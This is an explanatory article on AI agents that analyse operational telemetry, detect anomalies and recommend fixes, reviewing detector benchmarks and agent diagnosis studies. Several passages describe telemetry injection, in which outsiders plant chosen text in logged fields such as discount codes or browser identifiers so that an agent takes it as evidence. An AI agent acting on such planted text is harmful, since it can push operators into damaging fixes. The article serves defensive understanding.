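# Using AI to analyse operational logs and recommend fixes: how it fails and how it can be manipulated

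## How operational records become a recommended fix

Organisations that run software for other people, such as shops, banks and game publishers, record what that software does, and their engineers read the records when something breaks. AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations, means using machine learning to help notice faults, trace their causes, and propose or carry out repairs. The research firm Gartner introduced the term in 2016, according to Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 183 papers on language models in the field. They found that earlier machine-learning tools mostly stopped at sorting incidents or suggesting a solution. A language model can read free text and write commands, so a single system can now go from an error message to a repair.

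Most of the newer systems are agents, which are language models that call tools such as log queries or a command shell in a loop until they submit an answer or make a change. Reliability engineers use agents to keep services running. Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's records for signs of attack, use agents on much the same data.

### Three records of one failed request

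Engineers call the records telemetry. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, divide telemetry into logs (text records of single events), metrics (numbers measured over time) and traces (the path of one request through several services). Suppose a shopper types a discount code at an online checkout and gets an error page. The shop's systems might keep these records, invented here for illustration:

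```
LOG     2026-10-05 14:02:31 ERROR checkout: discount lookup failed
        after 3000 ms, code="SPRING-25", client=203.0.113.7,
        browser="Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0)"

METRIC  checkout errors per minute:  14:01 = 2   14:02 = 41

TRACE   request 7f3a: web server 3040 ms > checkout 3021 ms
        > discount database 3000 ms (timed out)
```

An engineer learns from the log line what failed and on what input. The metric shows that this was one of 41 failures in that minute, up from two in the minute before. The trace shows that the discount database accounted for the three seconds.

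The log line looks like one statement by the shop's software, but it has more than one author:

| Part of the log line | Who chose it |
|---|---|
| Date, time, `ERROR`, `checkout` | The shop's software |
| `discount lookup failed after 3000 ms` | The shop's software, which also measured the delay |
| `code="SPRING-25"` | The shopper, who could have typed anything |
| `client=203.0.113.7` | The shopper's network connection; a visitor can change the address but cannot put a sentence in it |
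| `browser="Mozilla/5.0 ..."` | The shopper's browser, and a visitor can set this to any text |

The discount code and the browser identifier are untrusted fields, meaning parts of a record whose content an outsider can choose. Untrusted fields are easy to confuse with the variable parts of a log line. Log software groups similar lines by reducing each one to a log template, which keeps the fixed wording and puts placeholders where the variable parts were. Only some of those placeholders stand for content an outsider can choose. In the example, the delay of 3000 milliseconds is variable, but the shop's own program wrote it.

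Logs record text from visitors because engineers need the input to understand a failure. If one odd character in a discount code makes the lookup hang, nobody can reproduce the fault without seeing that code. Pasquini and colleagues give two everyday examples. During a surge of "page not found" errors, the logs may contain the requested address and the browser identifier, and failed logins usually leave the username in the logs. An engineer or agent investigating an incident goes to the error lines first, and those are the lines most likely to contain text that an outsider chose.

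### From record to change

The checkout program writes its log line, and a collector copies it into a searchable store beside the metrics and traces. Either a fixed rule or an anomaly detector can then raise an alarm. A fixed rule might trigger on more than 20 checkout errors in a minute. An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal telemetry looks like and raises an alarm when new telemetry departs from it.

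The next step is root-cause analysis, which means working back from the symptoms to the fault that produced them. An agent doing this starts with the alarm, queries the stores, reads the results and decides what to query next. It may also fetch a runbook, a written procedure for a known kind of incident. In the example, it would probably read the error lines, follow the trace to the discount database, and look for anything that changed there shortly before 14:02. It then gives a diagnosis and recommends a remediation, or corrective action, such as undoing that morning's database update or restarting the database. If an engineer approves the recommendation, a person or a program makes the change in the live system.

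CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the open-source agent HolmesGPT, published an account of such a pipeline from STCLab, a company that makes software for managing online traffic. STCLab's two-person reliability team had good telemetry but too little time, and each alarm took 15 to 20 minutes of checking servers, metrics, logs and traces by hand. Now an alarm starts HolmesGPT, which investigates and posts a summary in the team's chat thread. A script merges duplicates, so about 40 alarms a day become 12 investigations, at roughly $0.04 each, and an engineer reads each result in under two minutes. The engineer saves time by reading mostly the agent's account of the records instead of the records themselves, which matters when the same engineer is also the safeguard against bad recommendations.

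### Advising, acting, and starting the agent

Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two modes of operation. With a human in the loop, the agent analyses the problem and recommends a fix, and an engineer carries it out. In fully autonomous operation, the agent does everything itself or passes its diagnosis to another agent with a command shell. Many products fall between these modes, with the agent preparing the change and a person approving it. This counts as human control, even though the person has done none of the diagnosis and may have little basis for judging it.

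The agent can change only what its operators give it access to change, however the product is labelled. Beth Adele Long, an incident specialist at Adaptive Capacity Labs, argues for read-only access during incidents. In an interview in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026; SRE stands for site reliability engineering), she says that write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and that responders have enough confusion already without having to undo a strange decision made at machine speed. The drawback is that recovery can be slower, because a read-only agent cannot restart a failed service while the engineer on duty is still getting to a computer.

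An agent also needs something to set it going, and there are three usual arrangements:

- An alarm starts it, as at STCLab.
- A person starts it with a ticket or a chat message. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who heard at 10 p.m. that about 44 software tests had stopped running, and asked the company's Claude model in the chat. Claude traced the disappearance to a feature switch that someone had turned on that morning.
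- A schedule starts it, and it looks for faults at fixed intervals whether or not anyone has noticed one.

These arrangements give outsiders different amounts of influence. Anyone who can send enough failing requests can set off an error alarm. If customers can file tickets, they can also write the agent's opening instructions. Outsiders can't control when a scheduled agent runs, but it still reads whatever text has accumulated in the logs.

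### Deployment in 2026

TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reported incident figures from Krafton, the Seoul company behind the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. Krafton engineer Junghun Kim presented them in June at a conference held by the monitoring company Datadog. Mean time to repair an incident fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and average time to detect one fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. Krafton had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to the talk.

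Kim credited this result to "the response platform that we built, not some sort of AI magic", though Krafton does give coding agents access to its incident data for debugging and drafting runbooks. The company had spent nine years refining how its teams respond to incidents. It had merged five monitoring tools into one, and it keeps data on who owns which code and how severe each incident is. Kim's figures do not show how much the agents contributed. People stay in charge at Krafton for now because, Kim said, AI can still misjudge an incident and some actions are hard to roll back.

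In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at a London conference, Palcuie of Anthropic's reliability team described asking Claude about a rise in server errors on New Year's Eve. Claude traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images. It found roughly 200 accounts sending these requests, then about 4,000 accounts registered in the same period, and concluded that they were fraudulent. Palcuie says he would otherwise have filed a software bug and never called the account-abuse team. He says Claude still does not fix incidents on its own, and offers his team's open vacancies as evidence.

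Published percentages of organisations that let software make changes unasked are less certain than they appear. The most useful independent figure comes from Bob Laliberte of the analyst firm TheCube Research, who surveyed 330 IT professionals in May about AI in networking decisions. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports the results he supplied: 28.5% for autonomous actions, 60% for recommendations with automation that a person triggers, 10% for recommendations only and 1.2% for alerts only. In his earlier surveys, the autonomous share was usually about 20%. The May survey covers networking, so it does not represent all of IT operations.

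Two surveys from the SANS Institute, a training organisation, cover security teams' use of AI. Vendors sponsor them, but SANS instructors write them. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 7% of practitioners using AI call their deployment fully autonomous, defined as operating "with very little oversight". The sample was 536 IT and security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026). A larger share, 39%, use AI for "automated incident response", a phrase that could cover anything from opening a ticket to cutting a machine off the network. Log analysis is the most common security task for generative AI, at 56%. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), based on 444 respondents, reports that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have them built into a defined workflow.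 A team without a defined workflow has no fixed point at which somebody must check the output.

Vendor figures vary much more widely. *Chapter 3*, from Darktrace, which sells AI security products, reports that 14% of security professionals allow AI to take remediation actions with no human in the loop. F5's *Your next SRE might be a machine* (2026) reports that 66% of organisations allow AI to adjust policies and configurations automatically to meet service targets. Both could be accurate, because they cover different kinds of action. Few people would object to AI adding server capacity on a busy afternoon, but more would object to it locking an employee's account on suspicion. Neither figure alone measures the share of companies that trust AI to fix things.

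The independent figures suggest that a minority of organisations let AI act alone in at least some part of their systems, and that the most common arrangement in networking is for AI to recommend an action and a person to start it. This is consistent with CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), which describes a meeting where senior reliability engineers placed most organisations "somewhere between copilots and autopilots". In Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), a vendor survey of over 1,300 people, 77% thought autonomous action would be valuable, but 95% wanted the AI to show its reasoning.

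### Three sources of bad advice

Incomplete records can lead to a wrong recommendation. Zhang and colleagues note that systems commonly lose metric data in transmission or storage, so a gap in a graph doesn't necessarily mean there is a fault. They also note that a failure in the monitoring equipment can leave traces incomplete. Monitoring can also fail to raise an alarm. In 2021 the press reported an outage at the Swedish payment service Swish before the contractor running its IT knew about it, according to TechTarget's conference report. In a vendor survey, NeuBird's *2026 State of Production Reliability and AI Adoption* (2026), 78% of organisations had experienced at least one incident in which no alert fired.

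STCLab had a milder version of this problem. Some of its systems send no logs to the central store, but HolmesGPT kept searching for them there. Once the runbooks listed which sources to skip, wasted tool calls fell from 16 to 2 per investigation. On one test alarm, the same model scored 4.6 out of 5 with runbooks. Without them it scored 3.6 and pursued three different wrong explanations. This result comes from a single alarm, scored by the team that built the pipeline, so the gain may differ elsewhere. Runbooks also go out of date, and the engineers at the CNCF meeting thought an outdated one was arguably worse than none because it can lead to confident but wrong action.

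A model error occurs when the records are adequate but the model draws the wrong inference from them. Palcuie's example is a cache where Anthropic's servers keep intermediate results. When the cache fails, the servers must redo a lot of work, so the graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Every time he showed Claude this pattern, it diagnosed a capacity shortage and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He says a written instruction would cover this case but not the other 99 in which the model mistakes correlation for causation, and that a new colleague would believe the capacity explanation immediately.

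Records can be complete, and an inference from them reasonable, even when someone has deliberately arranged what they contain. In what Pasquini and colleagues call telemetry injection, an outsider uses a public website in ways that make the system log text the outsider has chosen. An agent may later take that text for evidence.

An agent's accuracy on ordinary faults is weak evidence of its accuracy on faults arranged by an attacker. Nobody chooses where ordinary gaps and misreadings occur, so a team can estimate their rate from past incidents. An attacker picks the mistake, aims it at a harmful fix and can try again. Remedies for the two problems can also conflict. For example, logging failed requests more fully helps with missing evidence, but it also gives outsiders more room to write in the logs.

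All three look the same to an engineer reading a two-minute summary. In Bromiley's survey, only 32% of respondents said an AI security tool had never led their team in the wrong direction in the past year, while 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The question did not cover causes, so the answers don't show how many of these errors, if any, an outsider deliberately caused.

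## How software turns log lines into alarms, and where it errs

To raise an alarm from the text of logs rather than a simple count of errors, a program first reduces thousands of lines to a form it can compare with normal operation. Each step of that reduction can go wrong on ordinary data. Published accuracy figures for these programs are often close to perfect, but are a poor guide to how many false alarms an operations team will get.

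### From raw lines to event numbers

A log parser turns raw log lines into templates. *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Khan, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `Deleting block <*> file <*>`, a template from a storage program's code in which `<*>` marks a placeholder. Anyone with the source code could read the templates directly, but operators often run software whose source code they can't see, so the parser has to work out the templates from the finished messages.

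Suppose the online shop's checkout handles two orders:

```
14:05:01  order 8841 opened
14:05:02  order 8841 code SPRING-25 accepted
14:05:04  order 8841 paid in 412 ms
14:05:07  order 8842 opened
14:05:08  order 8842 code SPRING 25 accepted
14:05:10  order 8842 paid in 398 ms
```

The parser sets the times aside, compares the messages to see which words change, and numbers the templates it finds:

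```
1   order <*> opened
2   order <*> code <*> accepted
3   order <*> paid in <*> ms
```

The software then collects the lines that share an order number and lists their event numbers in sequence, so order 8841 becomes 1, 2, 3. This sequence doesn't show whether payment took 412 milliseconds or 41,200, so a detector that needs such values must keep them separately.

Order 8842 should also become 1, 2, 3, but its customer typed the discount code with a space. The shop ignores spaces in codes, so the order went through. The space still made the log line one word longer. A parser that compares only lines of equal length will treat that line as a new kind of event, numbered 4 instead of 2, and the order becomes 1, 4, 3.

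Parsers can also merge events that should stay separate. If "payment accepted" and "payment refused" both become `payment <*>`, a successful order and a failed one produce the same numbers. A common parser called Drain adds a line to an existing template when the two are similar enough. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, set the similarity threshold at 0.4. Raising the threshold tends to split more events and merge fewer.

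Many logs have no order number or other identifier to group lines by, so the software splits them into windows of a fixed length, such as 100 lines or one hour. In one supercomputer's logs, an hour averages about 1,300 lines, so an alarm on a one-hour window still leaves an engineer with many lines to read.

### Predicting the next event

DeepLog, published in 2017, treats a log rather like a sentence and predicts the next event from the ones before it. For each known event *k*, its neural network estimates

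```
P( next event = k | the previous h events )
```

and ranks the events from most to least likely. If the event that actually comes next is outside the top *g*, DeepLog raises an alarm. *ClusterLog* (2023) uses the same rule with *h* set to 10.

Suppose that after events 1 and 2 the model assigns a probability of 0.93 to payment, 0.05 to a refused card and 0.015 to a cancelled order. With *g* = 2, every cancellation at this point causes an alarm. With *g* = 3, cancellations cause no alarm, even if there is a sudden wave of them. Event 4, which the parser created by mistake for order 8842, was not in the training data, so that order causes an alarm under either setting.

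The rule accepts the *g* most likely events, however improbable some of them are. No single value of *g* therefore suits both a point in the log where many events are normal and a point where only one is. With *g* set to 9, the rule flags three of twelve equally normal events at the first point and accepts eight events that should almost never happen at the second.

Next-event detectors need only normal logs for training, which suits most organisations because they have plenty of those and few labelled faults. These detectors can also react before a window is complete. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, found that DeepLog raised its alarm after 14.3 lines on average in windows of 100. Language models have also been used for next-event detection. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a system called LogGPT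 adds a training stage that rewards the model when the observed log entry falls within its top predictions.

### Classifying a whole sequence

The other main design classifies a complete session or window as normal or anomalous. LogRobust and a convolutional neural network usually called CNN work this way. Both need labelled examples of past anomalies, and both convert the words of each template into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar wordings close together, so a slightly reworded message may not look completely new. This design gives later warnings. In one BGL window that Le and Zhang traced line by line, DeepLog raised an alarm after 11 lines, and the slowest classifier, PLELog, after 64.

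*NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that rewrites each template as a short sentence naming the component, what it did and how severe the event was. The classifier turns the sentences into vectors, averages them with extra weight on rare words, and gives the average to a set of decision trees. It takes about 10 milliseconds per session without a graphics processor, and it can show an analyst which sentences contributed most to the result. Ndichu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a fault consisting of normal events in the wrong sequence, because averaging discards their order.

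### Scores that depend on how the test is built

Researchers usually score detectors by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector catches. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean, and a perfect score is 1. High scores are common. *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems* (Wittkopp, 2024) reports F1 scores from 0.98 to 1.0 on public and industrial data.

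Most studies rely on the same few public datasets. HDFS contains logs from a distributed file system, and BGL comes from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. Le and Zhang ran five detectors on four such datasets and varied how they divided the data. In one version they shuffled all the windows before setting aside 20% for testing. In the other they trained on the first 80% of the log and tested on the rest, which is the only arrangement available to a team that wants to detect tomorrow's faults. On hourly windows from BGL, the results were:

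| Detector | F1, shuffled | F1, in time order | Normal windows flagged, in time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.927 | 0.426 | 56% |
| LogAnomaly | 0.931 | 0.483 | 45% |
| PLELog | 0.949 | 0.744 | 10% |
| CNN | 0.978 | 0.908 | 3% |
| LogRobust | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.1% |

Shuffling puts future events into the training data. When Le and Zhang kept those events out, DeepLog still caught 99% of anomalies, but it also flagged more than half the normal hours, largely because it treats every unfamiliar event as an anomaly. Like DeepLog, LogAnomaly predicts the next event, but it can match some new templates to old ones.

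The same mistake is still easy to make. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a root-cause analysis benchmark, rebuilt DeepLog for comparison and at first tested it on normal sequences from DeepLog's training data, where it scored 0.913. In a corrected test on fresh sequences, half of them anomalous, DeepLog flagged 74%. Even if it caught every anomaly, it also flagged nearly half the normal sequences. The corrected test had only 120 cases, so the exact rate is uncertain.

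HDFS has a different weakness, which is repetition. Xiao and colleagues counted 575,061 sessions but only 589 distinct combinations of event counts. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same event counts as some training session, so the test mostly measured recognition of familiar cases. When they kept identical sessions on the same side of the split, the F1 of one detector fell from 0.998 to 0.318. Plain logistic regression, one of the weaker methods on the random split, now scored highest at 0.934. These scores are averages and varied widely between groupings, but they are enough to show that the usual HDFS ranking is fragile. *LogCDM* (2026) likewise finds that strong compact detectors score within 0.005 of one another on randomly split HDFS, and concludes that the dataset can't rank them.

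Scores on BGL also vary widely between studies that keep the logs in time order. None of the six configurations that Xiao and colleagues tested scored above 0.492, whereas LogRobust reached 0.967 in Le and Zhang's tests. The two studies used different detectors, cut the timeline at different points and used different windows. Window length alone has a large effect, since LogRobust dropped to 0.810 when Le and Zhang replaced hourly windows with 100-line ones. A BGL score is therefore close to meaningless unless the detector, split point and window are reported with it.

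Labels can also be wrong, since engineers assign them by hand. Le and Zhang corrupted between 1% and 10% of the training labels. On HDFS, corrupting 1% cut the scores of LogRobust and CNN by more than a third, and corrupting 10% reduced them to 0.161 and 0.263. Repeated sequences probably made this worse, because one mislabelled sequence conflicts with all its correctly labelled copies. LogAnomaly, which trains on supposedly normal logs, fell only from 0.915 to 0.897 with 1% corrupted. So the classifiers that did best on clean, time-ordered data were also the most easily damaged by bad labels.

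*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) points out that some datasets label single lines and others label whole sequences. In a sequence-labelled dataset, normal lines inside a bad session inherit the anomaly label. A detector can score well on such a dataset without indicating which line matters.

### Why better parsing may not help

A more accurate parser does not necessarily lead to more accurate alarms. Khan and colleagues tested 13 parsers with seven detectors on logs from systems whose source code they had, which gave them the correct templates. They measured parsing accuracy by whether lines landed in the right group, whether each line received exactly the right template, and how many of the templates were correct. None of these measures correlated strongly with detection accuracy.

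In one case, two parsers grouped 37% and 40% of the messages correctly, but DeepLog scored 0.73 with one and 0.10 with the other. The parsers got different messages right, and a parsing score weights every message equally even though only some messages distinguish a fault from normal operation.

The result is limited, and most of the evidence for it comes from HDFS. Some correlations on that dataset were moderate, up to 0.66, but below the 0.7 that Khan and colleagues counted as strong. The other two datasets provide little evidence. OpenStack had four anomalous sequences, and no detector found any of them. The Hadoop test set had 11 sequences, and four of the detectors labelled every one anomalous whichever parser they used.

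Distinguishability, meaning that normal and anomalous sequences remain different after parsing, mattered more. Khan and colleagues merged common templates until at least some normal and anomalous sequences became identical. DeepLog's average score on HDFS fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and PLELog's from 0.635 to 0.226. This is the same mistake as merging "payment accepted" and "payment refused" in the shop example.

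A parser can also err by splitting one kind of event into many templates. One parser produced 39,998 templates for the HDFS logs when the correct number was 26, and DeepLog scored 0.263 with it. Le and Zhang found a milder form of this problem with Drain, which often creates surplus events. On logs from the Spirit supercomputer, DeepLog scored 0.609 with Drain and 0.755 with another parser, although Drain had ranked among the most accurate parsers in an earlier benchmark. Detectors that use the wording of templates coped better with surplus events. A team choosing a parser would therefore learn more from testing it with the detector they plan to use than from a published parsing score.

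### Language models as detectors

A language model can read the raw text of a log, so it does not depend on a parser. Otherwise the process stays the same. *LLM4Log* (2026), a systematic review, describes the usual steps as dividing the log into windows, encoding each window and computing a score or label.

Results depend mainly on whether the model has trained on the logs in question. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) compared fine-tuned models, which are trained further on labelled logs, with a model given only an instruction. Across the BGL, HDFS and Thunderbird datasets, the best fine-tuned models averaged an F1 of about 0.99. The model given only an instruction averaged 0.58, or 0.61 when asked to reason step by step. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), a benchmark on four datasets, also found fine-tuned models the most accurate,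 and recommends prompting alone when no labels exist.

Prompted models can miss many anomalies or raise many false alarms. With instructions alone, the model that Li and colleagues tested missed half the anomalies in BGL and 63% in Thunderbird. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) reports that untrained models caught most anomalies but flagged a great many normal events. Giving the model similar reference entries for comparison helped in some cases, but in others the same kind of method found no true anomalies.

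Prompted models also don't always give a usable answer. Li and colleagues left such responses out of their scores, but a live system has to handle them. Leaving them out may matter a good deal, because in *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a test on 75 security scenarios, the model GPT-OSS produced valid output for only 22.

Another model in that test, Llama 3.1 8B, did much better. It caught 45 of 51 anomalous scenarios, compared with 16 for Wazuh, a conventional security monitoring tool. Llama also flagged two of the 24 normal scenarios, an apparent false-alarm rate of 8.3%, though 24 scenarios are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

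The near-perfect scores for fine-tuned models should be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues kept their logs in time order, and a tuned Llama2 model still scored 0.996 on BGL. *LogCDM*, also using time order, reports 0.916 for a different language-model detector and 0.870 for its own model, which is roughly 920 times smaller. The gap is hard to explain because Li and colleagues do not give the length of their windows or the share of anomalies in their test sets. The weak results for prompting probably understate what the large models of 2026 could do, because the models in these comparisons have around eight billion parameters or fewer and some date from 2023. But running a large model on every window of a busy log would be expensive.

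### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's logs fill 1,000,000 windows a day, of which 100 are anomalous. A detector that catches 99% of anomalies and wrongly flags 0.5% of normal windows would find 99 of the anomalies and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Of the roughly 5,100 alarms the team gets, about 2% would be real.

In general, if *p* is the share of windows that are anomalous, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

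```
share of alarms that are real = r × p / ( r × p + f × (1 − p) )
```

The detector's behaviour is in *r* and *f*. The other term, *p*, belongs to the system it watches, and test sets usually contain far more anomalies than a healthy production system does. Here is the same detector at several values of *p*:

| Anomalous windows | Alarms that are real | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in BGL cut into 100-line windows | 96% | 0.97 |
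| 1% | 67% | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.28 |
| 0.01%, as in the example | 2% | 0.04 |

A paper could truthfully report the first row while a customer experiences the last row. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%, or one normal window in 10,000.

Experiments show the same effect. Le and Zhang varied the share of anomalies in the HDFS dataset from 15% to 0.1% by removing sequences. At 15%, LogRobust correctly raised no alarm on 99.4% of normal sequences, and 96% of its alarms were real. At 0.1%, it raised no alarm on 99.9% of normal sequences, but only 52% of its alarms were real and it missed about half the anomalies. On the Thunderbird dataset, where 27 of 19,919 test windows were anomalous, LogAnomaly raised no alarm on 95% of normal windows, but its F1 score was only 0.05.

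F1 can rise even as false alarms become more common. Ndichu and colleagues tested their classifier on 2.65 million security alerts. With a random split that preserved the share of anomalies, it flagged 0.14% of normal sessions and had an F1 of 0.929. When the data was split in time order, the false-alarm rate rose to 0.90%, but F1 also rose, to 0.939, because the later data contained many more attacks. Over the million windows in the example, those two rates would produce about 1,400 and 9,000 false alarms a day. Le and Zhang recommend that researchers also report specificity, the share of normal windows that a detector correctly passes. Specificity would show the increase in false alarms, but a reader also needs to know how rare anomalies are to work out how likely an alarm is to be real.

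STCLab's engineers needed two minutes per result, and at that rate 5,100 alarms a day would take 170 hours to read. Real workloads are lighter, because many false alarms share one harmless cause and a team can use software to merge them. The team can also raise the threshold and accept more missed faults. If it does neither, people start to skim or ignore alarms, which security teams call alert fatigue. An agent can read the alarms instead, but it then spends nearly all its time looking for the causes of faults that never happened.

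### Drift, lost records and wrong clocks

The gap between shuffled and time-ordered tests comes partly from drift, the gradual change in a system after the detector is trained. Developers reword, add and delete log messages. An earlier study of Microsoft's online services, which Le and Zhang cite, found that 30.3% of logs had changed in the latest version. If a developer at the shop changes "paid in" to "payment completed in", a new event replaces event 3 in every order, and DeepLog would flag them all. These false alarms would come just after a software release, when real faults are also more likely and the team most needs reliable alarms.

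Drift can be severe, as it was in BGL. Xiao and colleagues trained on the first 70% of its windows, which contained 1,524 templates. The remaining 30% introduced 1,222 more. Detectors that compare wordings can sometimes match a new template to an old one, but 418 of the new ones contained no word the model had been trained on. Ignoring unfamiliar events would be risky, because more than half the anomalous test windows contained at least one.

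Zhang and colleagues note that even minor changes to a system can significantly reduce a model's accuracy. The usual remedy is retraining, but they add that frequent retraining takes effort and can delay the model's response to sudden events. Retraining on recent logs also risks teaching the model to treat undetected faults, or records that an outsider has deliberately shaped, as normal.

The system can also run perfectly while its records arrive damaged. *Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025) lists events in the wrong order and sequences that end too early among the patterns that next-event detectors flag. Faults in a program produce those patterns, and so do faults in the equipment that collects its logs. For the shop's order 8841, which went through normally, the detector might receive any of these:

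| What happened to the records | Events received |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3 |
| The network lost the discount line | 1, 3 |
| The discount line arrived late | 1, 3, 2 |
| The collector sent the discount line twice after a timeout | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| The payment server's clock was five seconds slow, and the log store sorted by time | 3, 1, 2 |

A detector that has learned only the sequence 1, 2, 3 may flag any of the last four. One that ignores order, such as the classifier by Ndichu and colleagues, would not flag the late line or the slow clock, though a lost or repeated line would still change its average. If the software splits logs into time windows, a late record or a wrong clock can also move a line into the neighbouring window, so that one window appears to be missing an event and the other appears to have an extra one.

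It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Li and colleagues added what they call structural noise to between 5% and 25% of their data, and this lowered their tuned model's score less than changing the meaning of messages or the labels did. They did not test duplicates or clock errors separately. A team can measure its own exposure with fairly little effort by replaying a day of normal logs with some lines dropped, repeated or delayed, and counting the extra alarms.

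Missing records can hide a fault as well as look like one. If a program crashes and stops logging, DeepLog has no next event to compare with its predictions, so it raises no alarm. Detecting this failure requires a separate alarm that goes off when an expected log stops receiving entries.

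## How language models diagnose incidents and choose fixes

An alarm shows that something is wrong but rarely why. Engineers used to search several dashboards for the cause, and an agent can now do much of that searching in minutes. Agents are less reliable at deciding which of the records they find explains the fault. A repair can succeed even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

### One incident from alarm to fix

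At the online shop, checkout errors rose from two a minute to 41 at 14:02 because discount lookups were timing out. Suppose no attacker is involved. At 11:30 somebody updated the discount database and accidentally deleted an index, the structure that lets a database find one code without scanning all of them. At 14:00 the shop emailed a discount code to its customers. An agent might then work like this:

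| Stage | What the agent does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Reads the alarm | Checkout errors jumped at 14:02 |
| Metrics | Compares request counts across services | Discount lookups rose fivefold at 14:00 |
| Logs | Reads 20 recent error lines | Every lookup failed after 3000 ms |
| Traces | Follows three failed requests | Nearly all the time went on the discount database |
| Hypothesis | Suspects that the email brought too much traffic | Nothing yet |
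| Test | Looks up the figures for last month's email | The same rise in lookups, 4 ms each, no errors |
| New hypothesis | Lists what has changed since then | The database update at 11:30 |
| Test | Asks the database how it carries out a lookup | It scans every code, because the index is gone |
| Submission | Names the cause and recommends restoring the index | An engineer approves, and errors fall |

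The software adds each result to the model's input before the model writes its next query. This alternation of reasoning and action is known as ReAct. *RIVA* (2026), a study of agents that check system configurations, calls it the standard pattern for agents.

The comparison with last month's email is the most important step, because everything the agent had read before it was consistent with both too much traffic and a damaged database. An agent that stopped before the comparison would have recommended a larger database server, which might have reduced the errors for a while.

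*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for a service that slows down after a software release, but adds policy checks and a limited trial before any change reaches the whole system.

### Why an agent reads only a small part of the records

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, a set of 1,079 test incidents that the vendor built with Cornell Tech and Columbia University, comes with 50 GB of telemetry from 19 services. If all of that were text, at roughly four characters per token, it would fill a one-million-token input about 12,500 times. The agent therefore sees only the results of its own queries, and data it does not retrieve cannot inform its diagnosis.

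*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how small a selection of the available data agents examine. It describes a live test system with 90 problems for agents to diagnose and repair, running on Kubernetes, widely used software that manages programs across a group of machines. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, a research agent for reliability work that several of them had helped to build, and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before they first tried a fix. Two commands, one showing the state of the system and one printing a program's logs, made up about 87% of their read-only Kubernetes commands. The coding agents used only 2% to 3% of their tool calls to query metrics and traces directly.

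Stratus saves money by filtering telemetry before the model sees it. When both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the system had some unrelated disturbances, Stratus used about 464,000 tokens per problem and Claude Code used 1.71 million. Claude Code correctly diagnosed 62.6% of the problems, compared with 51.5% for Stratus. The agents differ in other ways, so Claude Code's higher accuracy may not be due to reading more telemetry.

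People also narrow the selection. At Anthropic, releases and settings changes happen so often that engineers built a curated tracker of the large ones. Palcuie gives Claude the time window of an incident, and Claude lists the changes made in that window and reads the code behind them. This is quick, but a small change that isn't in the tracker is easy to miss.

Storage limits have the same effect. Chawla (2026), in *Your AI SRE needs better observability, not bigger models*, reports that even GPT-5 could not reliably identify root causes from detailed telemetry when engineers at the database company ClickHouse tested it. Chawla blames short retention periods and missing detail more than the model. ClickHouse sells databases for storing telemetry, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but short retention does limit what an agent can diagnose. If the shop deleted its metrics after two weeks,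 the agent could not have compared today's traffic with last month's.

### Runbooks and past incidents

A general-purpose model has no information about a particular company's servers unless somebody supplies it. The simplest way to do that is with a file that the agent loads at the start. Palcuie wrote one that explains how a request travels through Anthropic's systems. A second file, shared across the company, describes the main tables in its data warehouse and how to look up more. Claude had both files when it uncovered the New Year's Eve fraud.

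For larger collections of runbooks and incident reports, software searches for the relevant passages, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The software divides the documents into passages and typically converts each one into a vector. When an alarm arrives, it finds the passages closest in meaning to the alarm and copies them into the model's input. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage of language models, because a team can update the documents without retraining. Bilal and colleagues point out that the needed information often exists but is hard to find, partly because teams use inconsistent names. For example, a search for "discount database" may miss a runbook for "promo-db".

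A close match can also mislead, because the search compares descriptions, and most of them describe symptoms. Suppose last year's discount timeouts came from a full disk, and an engineer fixed them by deleting old files. That report would match today's alarm almost perfectly, even though today's cause is a missing index. The agent should treat the report as a reason to check the disk. If it copies the old fix instead, it will delete files and the index will still be missing.

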